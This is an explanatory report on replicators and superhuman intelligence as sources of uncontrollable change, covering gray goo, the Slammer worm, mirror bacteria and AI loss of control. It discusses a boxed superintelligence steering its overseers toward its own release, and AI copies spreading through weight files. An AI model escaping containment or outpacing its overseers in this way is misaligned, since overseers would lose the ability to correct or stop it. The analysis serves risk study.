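# Fast Replicators and Superhuman Intelligence as Sources of Uncontrollable Global Change

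## Replicators, superhuman intelligence and the idea of uncontrollable change

People fear fast replicators and superhuman intelligence because either, once started, could change the world faster than anyone can steer or stop it. A replicator is a system that makes working copies of itself, which can make copies in turn. Bacteria and computer worms already do this, but a machine that builds more of itself out of soil and sunlight is still only an idea. Superhuman intelligence, or superintelligence, is the ability to reason, plan and invent much better than the best people in nearly every field. Neither worry is new. The survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* lists writers from the 1910s onward who feared that self-replicating machines would escape control and displace biological life. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who expected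 in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control.

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler introduced nanotechnology to general readers in *Engines of Creation* (1986). Chapter 11 opens by naming two basic dangers to humanity and the rest of life: replicating assemblers and thinking machines. Drexler uses "assembler" to mean a molecular machine that puts atoms and molecules in chosen places and can therefore build almost anything, including copies of itself.

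Drexler made the same argument about replicators and superhuman intelligence. In both cases, he wrote, "the evolution of genes has left life stuck", and whatever escapes the limit can displace whatever remains under it. Genetic evolution has confined life to one set of parts: DNA, RNA and ribosomes, the tiny machines in every cell that build proteins from genetic instructions. Engineers could use better parts to build a replicator that does all that an organism does and more, just as early transistor computers soon beat the best vacuum-tube machines. Artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s might crowd out real vegetation, and tough artificial "bacteria" might blow about like pollen and consume the biosphere within days. Nanotechnologists called this the "gray goo problem". Brains are also a product of genes, and they run at the pace of nerve cells.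 Machines could carry the same patterns of thought at a speed no brain can match, and groups of machines could out-think whole societies. Neither replicators nor intelligent machines would need malice to displace life, only a competitive advantage, even if they were better in no other way.

The solar-cell comparison is weaker than it looks. A solar cell catches light better than a leaf, but a plant also builds, repairs and reproduces itself from air, water and dirt, and no solar cell does any of that. The argument therefore depends mostly on the step from better parts to a better replicator, which nobody has demonstrated. Drexler later wrote in the anniversary edition, *Engines of Creation 2.0* (2006), that there is "simply no need to build tiny self-replicating machines", because desktop-sized factories would be simpler and more efficient. He also complained that popular culture had turned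 a misreading of the book into tales of ravenous "nanobots". The advantages of desktop-sized factories remove the commercial reason to build free-living replicators, but they do not settle whether somebody could build one.

### What a replicator needs

How can a machine build something as complicated as itself? Ordinary experience suggests that it can't: a factory is more complicated than the cars it turns out, so each generation of machines ought to be simpler than the last. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out an answer in a lecture of 1948, which appeared in print as von Neumann's *General and Logical Theory of Automata*. The lecture's imaginary machines sit in a reservoir where basic parts float about in large numbers. About a dozen kinds of part are enough. The replicator itself has three working pieces:

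1. A constructor, A, reads the description of any machine and builds that machine from the floating parts.
2. A copier, B, duplicates any description, in the way that a tape-punching machine duplicates a punched tape, without acting on what is in it.
3. A controller, C, first makes A build the machine in the description, then makes B copy the description, then puts the copy inside the new machine and turns it loose.

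If the description is of A, B and C themselves, the machine builds a second A, B and C and adds a copy of the description. The result is another complete replicator.

The machine uses its description twice, once as instructions and once as something to copy. The description therefore has to cover only A, B and C, and not itself, which avoids a regress. Five years before anyone knew the structure of DNA, von Neumann pointed out that the description does roughly what a gene does, and that random changes to it would act like mutations, most of them lethal. But if the description also covers an extra device, F, which the replicator builds as a by-product, a change in that part alters F without disrupting the copying, so the offspring inherit the change. Von Neumann also argued that machines need a minimum level of complexity to make machines at least as complex as themselves, and that those below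 it can only make simpler ones.

Real replicators differ in how much of this equipment they carry. A bacterium has all of it and needs only food. The virus T4, one of Drexler's examples, carries little more than its description, in the form of DNA, and a means of injecting it into a bacterium, whose machinery then builds more viruses. A computer worm carries even less, since it consists of code and every computer it reaches supplies the means to run and copy it.

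### What counts as superhuman intelligence

The standard definition comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) described a machine that could far outdo even the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones. Good thought it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Vinge, 1993, *The Coming Technological Singularity*).

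The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) similarly defines superintelligence by comparison with the best human brains. The full definition, given in the encyclopedia entry by TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala, covers practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. This breadth matters because superiority in a single field does not raise the same fears. Chess programs have been far better than any person for decades, and nobody fears that they will take over anything beyond chess.

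Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence. Weak superhumanity is a mind like a human one that runs faster. Strong superhumanity is a better kind of mind, which speed alone might never produce. Vinge asked whether a thousand years of life as a dog would add up to any human insight. Bostrom later distinguished three forms in the book *Superintelligence*, and *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, explains how they differ. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, only faster; electronic components can run about ten million times faster than neurons. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and it does best on jobs that split into parts. It is poorly suited to looking up a fact, because ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one, whereas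 one person working at ten times normal speed finishes in a tenth of the time. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all, just as people can do work that other animals cannot.

Bostrom held that any of the three forms of superintelligence could eventually produce the other two. Vinge's example of a sped-up dog doesn't contradict this, because a dog cannot study or build minds at any speed. A sped-up human researcher could do both, as could a large enough team.

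Speed, numbers and quality each make control difficult in a different way. Speed leaves overseers too little time to react. Large numbers produce more activity than overseers can inspect. If a system's thinking is better than the overseer's, the overseer might not understand the purpose of its plan, even with unlimited time and a complete record of it.

### Models, weights and agents

Today's candidates for superhuman intelligence are AI models. A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Programmers train a model rather than writing its rules by hand. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes training as an automatic process that uses examples to adjust a great many numbers in the model repeatedly, until the model performs its tasks well. The most important of these numbers are the weights,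 which set how strongly each part of the model affects the next. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and suitable hardware can run the model without the original developer's knowledge. Some developers let anyone download the file, in which case the model is called open-weight, while others guard it closely.

A model on its own only produces outputs. Developers turn it into an AI system by adding other software, such as a chat window and a filter against harmful content. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards a goal, work through many steps whose results it cannot know beforehand, and act on its surroundings with little or no human oversight. It might create files, use websites or hand part of the work to other agents. For example, an agent could buy a traveller's train ticket,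 find that the train is cancelled and book another, while a chatbot could tell the traveller which train to catch.

Von Neumann's scheme fits these systems fairly well. The weights and their supporting software serve as the description, a file transfer does the copying, and a computer that loads the file is the constructor. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, but a second copy needs only storage and a machine to run on. AI could therefore combine Drexler's two threats, replication and superhuman intelligence, in a single system.

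### Growth that feeds on its own product

In both processes, the output helps produce more output. New replicators build more replicators, and an AI system that is good at designing AI produces a better designer. Most technologies lack this property. A bridge does not help to build the next bridge, and a bomb destroys itself in use. Drexler wrote that devastating the Earth with nuclear bombs would take masses of exotic hardware and rare isotopes, whereas a single replicating speck of ordinary matter might do it.

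The idea reached a wide public in April 2000, when Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in the magazine *Wired*. Joy argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than the weapons of the twentieth century because their products could reproduce on their own, and he proposed that researchers give up some lines of work. Engineers had heard much of this before, but now it came from a leading technologist who was not hostile to technology, writing in a magazine that usually celebrated it.

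Replicators and superhuman intelligence differ in how they respond to obstacles. A replicator can be mindless, doing the same thing at every obstacle, so a barrier that stops one copy will probably stop a million. Populations of replicators can adapt through mutation and selection, but that takes generations and many failures, and a designer can try to prevent it. An intelligence can work out why the barrier is there and try something else. Vinge argued that people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection because they can run "what if" experiments in their heads, while natural selection has to try everything out in the world.

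This difference lies behind an early disagreement about confinement. Drexler judged that containing simple replicators would be "no great challenge", since they would have no intelligence and no design for escape. Laboratories behind several walls, or in space, would be enough. Preventing theft would be harder, because thieves are intelligent. Drexler also thought that people could use advanced AI safely inside rules or physical barriers. Vinge disagreed, and compared the AI to a person locked in a house by masters who want the prisoner's advice but think a million times more slowly. A year of the prisoner's planning would take about half a minute of the masters' time. Sooner or later, Vinge thought, the prisoner would find some helpful advice that also led to freedom. The argument holds only if the masters act on the advice, but they must do so to get any use from the prisoner, and that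 gives the prisoner some influence outside.

### Four meanings of "uncontrollable"

People use the word "uncontrollable" for at least four different conditions, and arguments about risk often slide from one to another.

A process can be unpredictable but easy to stop. The programmers of a strong chess engine cannot predict its next move, because that would require playing as well as it does, but they can switch it off whenever they like. A process is unstoppable if no available measure will halt it once it is under way. An avalanche is unstoppable for a minute or two, although ploughs can clear the road afterwards. A process is irreversible if nobody can undo its results, though many irreversible processes are easy to stop in time. Hunters could have spared the passenger pigeon in any year of the nineteenth century, but restraint could not restore the species after the last bird died in a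 Cincinnati zoo in 1914. Finally, some processes are merely unstopped, such as the spread of measles, which still kills people decades after an effective and cheap vaccine became available.

Definitions of "loss of control" in writing on AI combine several of these. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines it as the point when developers can no longer reliably "predict or steer" a system, which includes unpredictability. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, which is closer to unstoppability. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible,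 and only the impossible ones are irreversible in the strict sense. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026) called the term "poorly defined to date". Read loosely, it covers both a chatbot that slips past a content filter and a superintelligence that seizes resources across the world.

From here on, this report uses "uncontrollable" narrowly, to mean unstoppable or irreversible with the countermeasures people have at the time. The term does not cover processes that are only unpredictable or that people have merely failed to stop. "Loss of control" means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system that shapes their future.

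Even in the narrow usage, "uncontrollable" needs to specify who lacks control. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They stress that one group can have control while another has lost it. A householder may be helpless before a fire that the fire brigade puts out in minutes. In their account, control depends on a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which fails if any part is too slow or too weak for what it faces. They add that people can lose control without any machine gaining it. Gray goo would be the extreme case, since no person or machine would control it.

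Whether a process can be stopped also depends on when people try. A lid can put out a fire in a frying pan, but it is useless ten minutes later. Any process whose growth drives further growth may have a point of no return, a size or moment beyond which the available countermeasures can no longer reverse it. That point depends on how fast the process grows, how soon someone notices, and what countermeasures they have.

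## How replicators multiply and what limits them

A population of replicators with ample supplies, and nothing to destroy it, doubles at regular intervals. If it starts with N0 copies and has a doubling time T, then after a time t it has

N(t) = N0 · 2^(t/T)

copies. Drexler illustrated this with a machine of a billion atoms that can put a million atoms in place every second. It needs 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes, to build another like itself, which is roughly what a bacterium needs in good conditions. If only the original machine did any building, ten hours would produce 36 copies. But the copies build too, so ten hours is enough for 36 doublings, and 2^36 is about 69 billion. In less than a day, Drexler calculated, the machines would weigh a ton, and in less than two days they would outweigh the Earth.

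The early stages would be easy to miss. If the machines are mostly carbon, all 69 billion together weigh about a milligram, and the growing population reaches a ton only eight hours later.

Drexler pointed out that the bottle of chemicals would run dry long before the replicators reached any of the larger figures. The growth law holds only while every copy has the supplies the first one had. A bottle with a kilogram of usable ingredients would be empty after about fifteen and a half hours, and one twice as large would last only 17 minutes longer.

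### Running out of supplies

The usual way to describe growth towards a limit is the logistic equation,

dN/dt = bN(1 − N/K).

Here dN/dt is how fast the population grows, and b is the copying rate, the number of new copies each existing copy makes per day (or per second) when supplies are plentiful. b equals 0.69/T. K is the carrying capacity, the largest population that the available material, energy or hosts can support. While N is a tiny fraction of K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. When N reaches half of K, each copy reproduces at half speed, and at K growth stops.

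A population at only 1% of its carrying capacity is less than seven doubling times from the halfway mark. The carrying capacity therefore limits the damage, but people would have little warning. How much it limits the damage depends on what the replicator consumes. A machine that needs a special synthetic ingredient can't outgrow the supply of that ingredient, whereas one that lived on soil and sunlight would have a carrying capacity on the scale of the biosphere.

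Other limits can slow growth well before supplies run out. Fast nanomachines, for example, would have to get rid of their waste heat. Copies in the middle of a dense colony also use up the supplies around them, so unless something carries them to fresh supplies, only the colony's edge keeps growing. The colony's radius then increases at a steady speed, which is much slower growth than repeated doubling.

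### Clean-up and the point of no return

Now suppose that people, predators or ordinary wear remove copies at a rate d, a fixed proportion of the population per day. Far below the carrying capacity,

dN/dt = (b − d)N.

The population shrinks only if the removal rate d exceeds the copying rate b. This means each copy must have a more than 50% chance of being destroyed within one doubling time. Removing copies at 90% of the copying rate makes the doubling time ten times longer, but the population still grows. Epidemiologists call the ratio b/d the reproduction number. It is the average number of people each infected person infects, and an outbreak grows if it is above 1.

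Removing a fixed proportion takes more and more work as the population grows, and clean-up crews do not multiply by themselves. A more realistic assumption for an emergency is that people can remove at most C copies a day, however many there are. Then

dN/dt = bN − C.

The two terms balance when N* = C/b. Below that size, the crews remove copies faster than new ones appear, and the population dies out. Above it, the crews fall further behind every day and cannot catch up at that capacity.

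If a replicator doubles every three days and crews can remove 10,000 copies a day, the copying rate b is 0.231 per day and the threshold N* is 10,000/0.231, or about 43,000 copies. A single copy grows to that number in 15.4 doublings, or about 46 days. Crews who start work when there are 40,000 copies destroy the last one after 11 days. If they start 15 hours later, when there are 46,000, then after a month of work they face about 2.8 million. Just above the threshold, the population hardly grows because removals cancel most of the copying, and this could easily be mistaken for success. Growth then speeds up as the fixed number of removals becomes negligible compared with the number of new copies.

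More capacity raises the threshold in proportion but adds little time before the population reaches it. With ten times the crews, N* is about 430,000, which the population reaches only ten days later. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* gives a similar result for contact tracing, in which health workers find and isolate the people a patient may have infected. The modelled outbreak exceeded a capacity of 800 people under observation after 13.9 days on average, and a capacity of 8,000 after 22.5 days.

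The figure of 43,000 depends on several assumptions:

- The copying rate stays constant, so the population must be far below its carrying capacity.
- Nobody removes anything before the clean-up begins, and the crews then work at full capacity until the end.
- Crews can find copies as easily when they are rare as when they are common.
- The copies do not hide, resist or change, and no more arrive from elsewhere.
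- Chance plays no part. In reality a very small population may die out by luck; the modelled outbreak had only an 81.2% chance of ever reaching 800.

Relaxing the first assumption changes the threshold only slightly. With a carrying capacity of one million, it rises from about 43,000 to 45,000, and a population that passes it levels off at about 955,000. The logistic equation also has a maximum growth rate, bK/4, here about 58,000 copies a day. Crews who could remove more than that would eliminate a population of any size. If they can remove only fewer, the outcome depends on the population when they start. *Bifurcations in an epidemic model with constant removal rate of the infectives* (2004) likewise found that, for some settings, an epidemic's outcome can depend on its starting state.

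### Do real outbreaks have such a threshold?

COVID-19 prompted researchers to study what happens when countermeasures reach their limits. Scarselli, Budanur and colleagues (2021), in *Discontinuous epidemic transition due to limited testing*, simulated a population of ten million in which health workers could test 1,000 people a day and quarantined the contacts of everyone who tested positive. Without testing, a slightly more contagious disease infected slightly more people. With testing, the outbreak stayed tiny if each infected person would otherwise have infected fewer than about 2.5 others, but just above that value, about half the population eventually caught the disease. Once there were more suspected cases than tests, infected people waited longer for a test and infected others in the meantime, so growth became faster than exponential.

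Italian case counts accelerated similarly during the second wave in 2020, while the share of tests that came back positive rose. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, since other influences on transmission also changed that autumn.

A single shock can also make a stable system unstable. Contreras, Dehning and colleagues (2021), in *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate*, modelled a country the size of Germany that receives 4,000 undetected infections, most of them within a week, as when holidaymakers return. The outbreak subsided if contact tracers could keep up with 718 new cases a day, but grew out of control if their limit was 470. In another simulation, a modest increase in social contact caused slow growth for about 100 days, then a steep rise once cases exceeded the tracers' limit. Contreras and colleagues note that overload also delays tracing,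 eventually making it useless. The real C can therefore fall when it is needed most, so it is optimistic to treat C as a constant, as the formula does.

Field evidence comes from campaigns to eradicate invasive species. In *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns*, Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues (2012) examined 173 campaigns against plants, invertebrates and plant diseases, of which 50.9% succeeded. Success was more likely if the campaign began before the infestation reached a critical extent and within four years of its discovery. In an analysis of 53 infestations cited in *Successful Eradication of the Asian Longhorn Beetle, Anoplophora glabripennis, from North-Eastern Italy*, Rejmánek and Pitcairn put the chance of eradication at about 50% for areas of 0.1 to 1 hectare and about 25% for areas of 100 to 1,000 hectares. The chance declines gradually rather than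 dropping sharply at one size, as expected when the data combine species with different doubling times and crews with different budgets, because each case has its own threshold.

Valliere, Parra and Algiers (2026), in *Management inputs, site conditions, and fire history shape outcomes*, resurveyed 279 patches of invasive plants in a Californian park after up to two decades of treatment. About 86% had shrunk, but only 23% had disappeared. This contradicts the simple formula dN/dt = bN − C, according to which a population that has begun to shrink does so faster and faster until it is gone. Part of the reason is presumably that the last plants are the hardest to find. Crews also move on to other sites, and some plants regrow from seed in the soil. Suppressing a replicator is thus more common than eliminating it, and the suppression lasts only as long as somebody keeps up the work.

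### The cost of a delay

If nobody acts for a time D, a population with doubling time T multiplies by 2^(D/T). This delay includes the time people take to notice the problem, agree on a response and get equipment into place.

Suppose someone notices 1,000 copies and the clean-up begins 30 days later. If the population doubles every 30 days, there are then 2,000 copies, and crews need to remove about 46 a day to stop the growth. If it doubles every three days, the population has grown 1,024-fold to just over a million, and crews need to remove about 237,000 a day. After the same delay, the fast case requires about 5,000 times as many daily removals, because the population is 512 times as large and each copy reproduces ten times as fast.

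The formula also gives the longest possible delay before clean-up must start, which is T times the number of doublings between detection and the point of no return. In the earlier example, where that point is 43,000 copies, crews who learn of the replicator at 1,000 copies have about 16 days to start. Detecting it at 100 copies would give them ten more days, as would a tenfold increase in clean-up capacity. Better detection may well cost less than the extra capacity.

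### The Slammer worm

The clearest measurements of a very fast replicator come from the computer worm Slammer, or Sapphire, which began to spread on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during the first minute. The worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000.

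Slammer was only 376 bytes long and fitted into a single packet, the unit in which the internet carries data. An infected machine sent copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed, about 4,000 a second on average, without waiting for replies. With 75,000 vulnerable machines among about 4.3 billion possible addresses, about one packet in 57,000 would have hit a target, so each infected machine would have found a new victim roughly every 14 seconds. That implies a doubling time of about ten seconds, close to the measured value. Code Red, a worm of 2001, had to wait for an answer from each address it tried, and its doubling time was 37 minutes.

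Two things ended the worm's growth without any human response. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003), by the same six researchers, explains that more and more packets went to machines that were already infected or immune, an effect described by the bracketed term in the logistic equation. The copies also clogged the network and competed with one another for bandwidth. With a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, the logistic equation alone predicts that the worm would spread from one machine to 90% of its targets in under three minutes. After about three minutes, however, the worm had reached its top rate of 55 million packets a second, and large parts of the network could carry no more.

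Network operators reacted quickly by ordinary standards. Within an hour many sites were blocking Slammer's packets, which were easy to recognise and used a channel that few other programs needed. The filters relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread, because the worm had already infected almost every vulnerable machine. That had taken only about 16 doubling times, and an hour was more than 400. With Code Red, an hour's delay would have meant about three times as many infections. Moore and colleagues concluded that only automatic defences could react in time.

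Microsoft had released an effective patch for the flaw about six months before the outbreak, but owners needed to install it in advance. For a worm that searches at random, each patched machine reduces the carrying capacity and makes the remaining targets harder to find. If owners had patched half of the vulnerable machines, Slammer would have had half as many victims and taken twice as long to double.

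Slammer's traffic alone led to cancelled flights and put cash machines out of service, although the worm carried no instructions to destroy anything. Moore and colleagues warned that a subtler worm could have stopped sending packets once it had infected every machine it could, and stayed hidden on them for later use.

### Copying errors

So far we have assumed that every copy is perfect. Copying errors can end a lineage or change it, depending on how common they are and what effects they have.

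Suppose a replicator's description has L essential instructions, the copier gets each one wrong with probability u, and any error is fatal. The chance of a flawless copy is q = (1 − u)^L. Only flawless copies continue the line, so its copying rate falls from b to bq, and the line dies out if bq is less than the loss rate d. With 100,000 instructions and one error per 100,000, only 37% of copies are flawless. A machine that builds two copies before it wears out then leaves 0.74 working successors on average, so its lineage disappears. With three copies, the average rises to 1.1 and the lineage just about survives. Biologists call this limit the error threshold, and it means a more complicated replicator needs a more accurate copier.

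Errors can help a lineage adapt only if they occur in the description, since a mistake in building one machine's body disappears with that machine. The altered machine must also still work, and it must copy itself faster or survive longer than the others, so that its descendants come to outnumber theirs. Drexler doubted that engineered replicators would often still work after such errors. Most computer programs fail when changed at random, whereas living things have inherited an ability to vary in useful ways from a long line of evolved ancestors.

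Drexler also proposed giving each replicator several copies of its instructions, which it would compare to correct mistakes. With three copies and a majority vote, an instruction goes wrong only if at least two of its copies are wrong. In the example above, that cuts the share of faulty machines from 63% to about one in 33,000. About two million of the 69 billion machines that Drexler's replicator produces in ten hours would still be faulty. Five copies would reduce that to about 70, and seven would probably leave none.

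Most faulty machines would be harmless because they would not work. The dangerous exception is an error that removes a built-in limit, such as the counter Drexler suggested to stop replicators after a fixed number of copies. If an error disabled the counter in a single machine, that machine's descendants would keep doubling after all the others had stopped. Comparing copies of the instructions guards against random errors, but not against a design flaw that all the copies share or against deliberate changes. Computers copy files so accurately that worms rarely mutate by accident, and new versions appear because people write them.

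## Self-replicating machines and engineered organisms

Nothing that people have built has yet spread through the physical world as Slammer spread through computers. Three possible replicators get most of the attention. Nanomachines that feed on living matter exist only in calculations. Mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known life, do not exist either, though chemists can make some of the parts. Gene drives, stretches of DNA that pass to more than half of an animal's offspring, already work in caged laboratory populations.

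### Gray goo and its waste heat

For fourteen years, no one checked in detail whether Drexler's replicators could consume the biosphere within days. Freitas (2000) then asked, in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy*, how fast such machines could turn all life on the Earth's surface into copies of themselves, and what would slow them down.

Rock would be a poor source of material and energy for the machines. The designs of the time were for machines made largely of diamond-like carbon, and carbon makes up about 23% of living matter but only 0.03% of the Earth's crust. Rock also holds almost no energy that a machine could use. Living matter contains both carbon and usable energy, and there are about five trillion tonnes of it.

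Freitas estimated that the smallest plausible replicator would contain 70 million atoms and copy itself in about 100 seconds. The descendants of a single machine would convert everything in just over two hours if food were always within reach, but finding more food would take time. Machines that drifted on the wind would need three to four weeks to get from one release site to the far side of the Earth, although 10,000 evenly spaced sites would cut this to six hours. Existing designs also needed so much sulphur, a scarce element, that gathering it could make copying up to 41 times slower.

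Waste heat sets a tighter limit. Building a kilogram of diamond-like machinery would release about 100 megajoules, roughly the energy in three litres of petrol. Converting all living matter would therefore release about 5 × 10^23 joules. The Earth loses heat by radiating it into space, and it radiates more only if it warms. In Freitas's model, a planet 4°C warmer radiates about 10^16 watts more. At that rate, radiating away the heat from the conversion would take 5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 20 months.

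The calculation assumes that the machines end up weighing as much as all of today's life. Elsewhere Freitas limits their mass to that of the carbon in living things, which is 23% of the total. With that limit, the same division gives four to five months.

Both figures assume that the machines keep the warming to 4°C, which Freitas took to be about the smallest change that climatologists would notice at once. Machines that heated the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water could work faster, completing their final doubling in about 12 days. Freitas found this reassuring because hotter machines are easier to detect, but they also leave less time to act. The heat limit also takes effect late. In one of Freitas's examples, with a warmer Earth and a copying time of 100 seconds, heat starts to slow the machines only when they weigh 50 million tonnes. One machine could multiply to that mass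 in under two hours if it had ready access to food. Defenders would then have about seven months to act against replicators that already weighed 50 million tonnes.

Other readers proposed ways around the heat limit. Peter McCluskey pointed out that the machines would not have to digest everything at once. They could cut plants and animals into pieces too small to live and leave the energetic chemistry for later, which would be just as deadly to people. The mailing-list post *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* suggested that somebody could scatter dormant seeds for months and have them all start growing together, so that the global temperature would give little warning. Both objections assume a designer who wants to do harm, whereas the heat limit is more useful against an accident.

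Very slow replicators would face a different obstacle, because plants grow back. Freitas estimated that they would have to remove between 0.4% and 10% of living matter a year to outpace its recovery. Replicators could also multiply unseen on the seabed, where methane and dissolved carbon dioxide hold over ten times as much carbon as all life. Freitas calculated that their heat would be detectable once they together weighed about 20,000 tonnes, less than a billionth of that carbon supply, but only with thermometers in the right places.

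An omnivorous replicator would be very hard to design. Freitas thought the greater near-term risk was a simple machine that fed on a single energy-rich material, such as the rubber in tyres or the tar in asphalt. The world's roads contain about 30 billion tonnes of asphalt, and traffic would carry the machines from one stretch to the next. Regular inspection and decontamination might be enough to stop them.

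### Could anyone build one?

The chemist Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize in 1996, thought no one could build the assemblers Drexler had described. Smalley argued that an assembler would need a separate finger to control each atom in a reaction, and that these fingers would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of the atoms. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the letters in which the two argued about this.

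Drexler answered that nobody had proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without them, and an assembler would likewise hold reactive molecules in the right position and let them react. Smalley replied that a tool resembling an enzyme needs water, and that chemistry in water cannot produce steel or a silicon crystal. Drexler said that the proposed factories would bring molecules together with conveyors and mechanical arms, not enzymes, and that exact positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, and that the reactions that could work reliably would make "a very, very short list".

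Drexler and Smalley's dispute depends mainly on how many chemical reactions people can steer by position alone, and neither offered an experiment to settle it. Smalley overstated the need for water, since chemists had run enzymes in nearly dry organic solvents since the 1980s. Drexler had detailed calculations, but even a handful of successful reactions would fall far short of a machine that performs millions of them without a serious mistake and then builds another machine. Smalley's argument counts against self-replicating machines made of diamond, but not against replicators that work like bacteria.

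Building factories instead of free-living nanomachines, as Drexler proposed, would also reduce the risk of an accident. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, summarised *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a paper written with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. Phoenix and Drexler proposed factories whose tiny machines stay fixed in place, like equipment on an assembly line, and work on chemicals that people supply. One factory could still build another, so production could double repeatedly, but a machine taken out of the factory could do nothing on its own. To make gray goo, somebody would have to add the means to move about, find natural materials, digest them, extract energy and carry a full set of instructions. A factory needs none of these, so they would not appear by mistake.

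*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes two further precautions for machines that do copy themselves. In a "broadcast" design, the machine stores no instructions and receives each one from a transmitter. In a "vitamin" design, the machine needs an ingredient that only people can provide. Neither kind of machine can replicate outside the factory, so the carrying capacity there is zero.

Phoenix and Drexler make a strong case that a runaway would not happen by accident. They do not rule out a deliberate one, and Phoenix thought talk of gray goo distracted people from deliberate abuse of nanotechnology. Their case assumes that nobody will want machines that work unattended outdoors, for instance to clean up pollution. Such machines would need several of the missing abilities.

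### Mirror life

Many biological molecules are chiral, meaning they come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its DNA from right-handed units and its proteins from left-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Evolution cannot produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps, and all the molecules would have to be reversed at once.

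In 2019, the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million for research that aimed to design, build and "safely deploy" mirror cells (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), 38 scientists, including some who had wanted to create mirror bacteria, warned against doing so. They wrote that most of them had been sceptical of the danger at first, but they could not rule out that a mirror bacterium would invade many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including people.

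A mirror-image bacterium would be unremarkable in a flask of suitable food. Outside the flask, its fate would depend on how fast it copied itself and how fast it was removed. Reversed chirality lowers both rates, so the danger depends on which one falls further.

A mirror bacterium would copy itself more slowly because most natural sugars and amino acids would have the wrong handedness, but it would not necessarily starve. Some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and bacteria can get nitrogen, phosphorus and sulphur from simple salts. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, expect slower growth but not starvation, and point out that natural selection would favour any mutant that could use more of the food around it. Mirror microbes that live on carbon dioxide would have even less trouble because, as The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* notes, many of them need only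 nutrients without handedness.

The rate at which mirror bacteria are removed might fall much further. Viruses kill more bacteria than anything else, but they could not multiply in a mirror cell because it could not read their genes. Single-celled predators might swallow mirror bacteria but could not digest them with enzymes. Many of the poisons that bacteria use against one another would also not work on them. Cooper and Sweere cite an experiment in which researchers could still detect mirror DNA in pond water after a year, whereas ordinary DNA lasted only a day. But a living mirror cell could still dry out, overheat or lose the competition for food, and chirality hardly affects those risks.

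Immune systems depend on handedness too. The innate immune system, the body's first line of defence, recognises microbes by molecules that fit its receptors, and a mirror microbe's molecules would have the wrong handedness to fit. The adaptive immune system, which produces antibodies, is more flexible and could in principle bind to mirror molecules. But it usually responds only after a signal from the innate system, and it relies on enzymes that cut up a microbe's proteins and display the pieces. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies.

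A mirror bacterium could kill its host without toxins or any special means of invasion. Ordinary bacteria constantly slip through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and a healthy immune system destroys them. If it failed to destroy mirror bacteria, even slow growth could eventually kill the host. Cooper and Sweere compare this to being born without certain parts of the immune system. One such condition disables many innate receptors, and another stops the display of protein fragments. Both cause severe infections from early life and kill 40% or more of patients despite aggressive treatment. Mirror bacteria would probably evade more defences than either condition removes.

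Some defences would still work. Immune cells can swallow latex beads without recognising them, and the reactive oxygen they use to kill microbes has no handedness. It is hard to predict how much this would help. Working defences might compensate for failed ones that act in parallel, but where each defence depends on the one before it, a single failure could disable the whole sequence.

Drugs would offer partial protection at best. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* reports that, in simulations, antibiotics bind less well to mirror bacterial targets. According to Cooper and Sweere, two existing families, fluoroquinolones and sulphonamides, should remain as potent. However, antibiotics normally work together with the immune system, and every patient infected with mirror bacteria might be like someone whose immune system has failed.

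### Would mirror bacteria really spread?

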